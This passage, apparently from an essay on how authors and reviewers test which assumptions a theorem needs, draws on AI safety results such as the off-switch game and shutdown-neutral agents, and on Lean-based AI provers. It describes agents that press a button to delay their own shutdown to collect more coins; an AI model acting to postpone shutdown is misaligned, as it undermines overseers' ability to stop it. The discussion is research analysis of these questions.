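|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| No discounting | 9 | No finite penalty is enough |

The theorem still holds if the author deletes either assumption alone, so each looks like a tractability assumption. But the theorem needs at least one of them to bound the future reward at stake. Similarly, in the off-switch game, always waiting is optimal if either the AI has seen nothing informative that the human hasn't or it can report everything it has seen, so the author can drop one condition as long as the other holds.

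Ghassabani and colleagues describe a simple procedure that avoids this mistake. The tester goes through the assumptions in order and permanently removes each one if the conclusion still follows from those that are left. Putting each assumption back before testing the next would make both discounting and the end date look dispensable. The procedure ends with a set from which no more assumptions can be removed, but there may be several such sets. If the assumptions are a and b and the conclusion is "a or b", the procedure keeps whichever is tested second.

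If a theorem has ten assumptions, removing them one at a time takes ten tests, but there are 1,023 possible groups to remove. Many of these groups need no test, because if the conclusion no longer follows without one group, it also doesn't follow without a larger group that contains it. The procedure may still get stuck, because people can't always tell whether a conclusion follows.

Removing one assumption can also make others more important, as happened with reachability and unlimited time in Cifuentes's version of the world-model theorem. Anyone who had already classified those assumptions would have to test them again.

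### The weakest condition

After finding a counterexample, an author or reviewer will naturally ask how much of A the result needs. Looking for the weakest sufficient assumption doesn't help, because that assumption is the result itself. Ghassabani and colleagues find that the most general system that still has a given property is one about which we assume only that property. Similarly, the weakest condition under which an AI accepts shutdown is that it accepts shutdown.

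A condition is helpful if people can check it without already knowing whether the conclusion is true. For example, an engineer can check the redundancy condition in the off-switch game by comparing what the AI observes with what its user observes. The condition that an evaluator's errors cancel for every policy is harder to use because it nearly restates the claim that behaviour which looks good is good.

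### A conclusion that changes along the way

An author who removes an assumption sometimes has to change a definition, which may change what the conclusion means even if its wording stays the same. Thorstad discusses work in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long they run before shutdown. The agents were also close to optimal on a measure called Usefulness, which compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length.

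Suppose an agent can collect one coin before it shuts down, or two if it first presses a button that delays the shutdown. An agent that always presses the button collects two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have perfect Usefulness, because each collects everything it can in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, but a reader of the headline result might think that neutrality doesn't reduce what an agent collects.

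Authors and reviewers can write the old and new conclusions side by side and check whether the new one implies the old one. Software can do part of this. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean service that compares a proof with a separately stored statement and rejects the proof if it proves a weaker or reworded theorem. But someone has to get the stored statement right. *AIProver* (2026) distinguishes checking that a proof is complete and follows the rules, which Lean does, from checking that the formal theorem has the same meaning as the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions. A separate judge has to do the second check. *VALG* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in machine-learning theory, notes that automated provers generally take the target statement as given and do not decide whether a revised statement still answers the original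 research question.

### What AI provers have made cheap

Once a theorem is in Lean, an author can quickly test which hypotheses its proof needs. Xin and colleagues' free service took about a second to check a proof in tests on 5,000 competition problems. An author could delete each of ten hypotheses in turn and find out within minutes which deletions break the proof, though research-level proofs may take longer to check. Where the proof breaks, an AI agent could look for a new one. If it finds none, that is a reason to search for a counterexample, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is necessary. One of the service's tools looks for a counterexample or a proof that the statement is false.

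Getting the theorem into Lean is the larger job, and according to *PaperFormalizer* it can take weeks by hand, even for someone fluent in both Lean and the subject. Agents now do much of this work. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports machine-checked proofs for seven research papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The checking exposed a gap in one published proof. *Paper2Lean* (2026) applies a similar system to 20 papers on optimisation and names omitted or implicit assumptions as one of the main difficulties.

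*PaperFormalizer* gives the most detail about assumptions. Its developers ran it on three of their own papers. In the paper on extreme shocks, five of the seven results needed revision, and in another paper, 15 of the 29 did. For the extreme shocks paper, the agents also spelled out 94 interpretations that the text had left implicit, and all seven results ended up with complete Lean proofs. The revisions mostly corrected statements or added missing conditions. Removing unnecessary conditions requires the same tools, but someone has to ask the agents to do it.

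Assumptions can also enter a proof through citations, as the finiteness assumption did in one theorem about the partially observable off-switch game. *PaperFormalizer* and *Beyond the Library* usually accept earlier papers' theorems without proving them again. *PaperFormalizer* lists these theorems as explicit assumptions and checks whether the new paper uses a cited theorem for more than it states.

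### What conferences ask of reviewers

The reviewer instructions for two of the largest machine-learning conferences mention assumptions only briefly, and neither set asks reviewers to check whether a paper's conclusion depends on them. ICML (2026) asks whether proofs are correct and "based on reasonable assumptions". NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of theory papers to weigh the appropriateness of assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. Such norms can keep a familiar assumption from being questioned, whether or not it is harmless, as happened with iceberg transport costs in economics.

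The *paper information checklist* for NeurIPS tells authors to point out strong assumptions and how robust their results are to violations of those assumptions. ICML's *paper best practices* call for authors to state every assumption formally and make the conditions of their theorems easy to find.

Reviewers may not have checked the proof at all. NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line, and ICML's five-level scale for reviewer confidence mentions careful checking of the mathematics only at the highest level. A Lean file might not help, because the NeurIPS handbook classes source code as supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read.

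A reviewer with only a few hours can still write out the conclusion, search the proof for each assumption and set the parameters to their extreme values. They can also try the theorem on a model with two states and two actions, which is often large enough for a counterexample. The off-switch theorem can fail when the human cannot see everything, and the table of four payoffs that shows this takes minutes to check, although it was harder to find. ICML invites reviewers to ask roughly three to five questions whose answers could change their assessment. A reviewer could use one to ask whether the authors know of a case where the result fails without a particular assumption. The authors can answer with a short counterexample or admit that they don't know of one. NeurIPS lets authors present new results in a reply of up to 10,000 characters, but doesn't let them submit a revised paper.

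Proving a result under weaker assumptions usually takes a separate paper. Eight years passed between the original off-switch game and its partially observable version, and about one year between the world-model theorem and its extension to agents that cannot see the whole state. Researchers have a reason to write such papers, because ICML counts removing restrictive assumptions from earlier results as a form of originality. Meanwhile, a reviewer who doubts an assumption can ask the authors to add a sentence describing it as "used in our proof, not known to be necessary".
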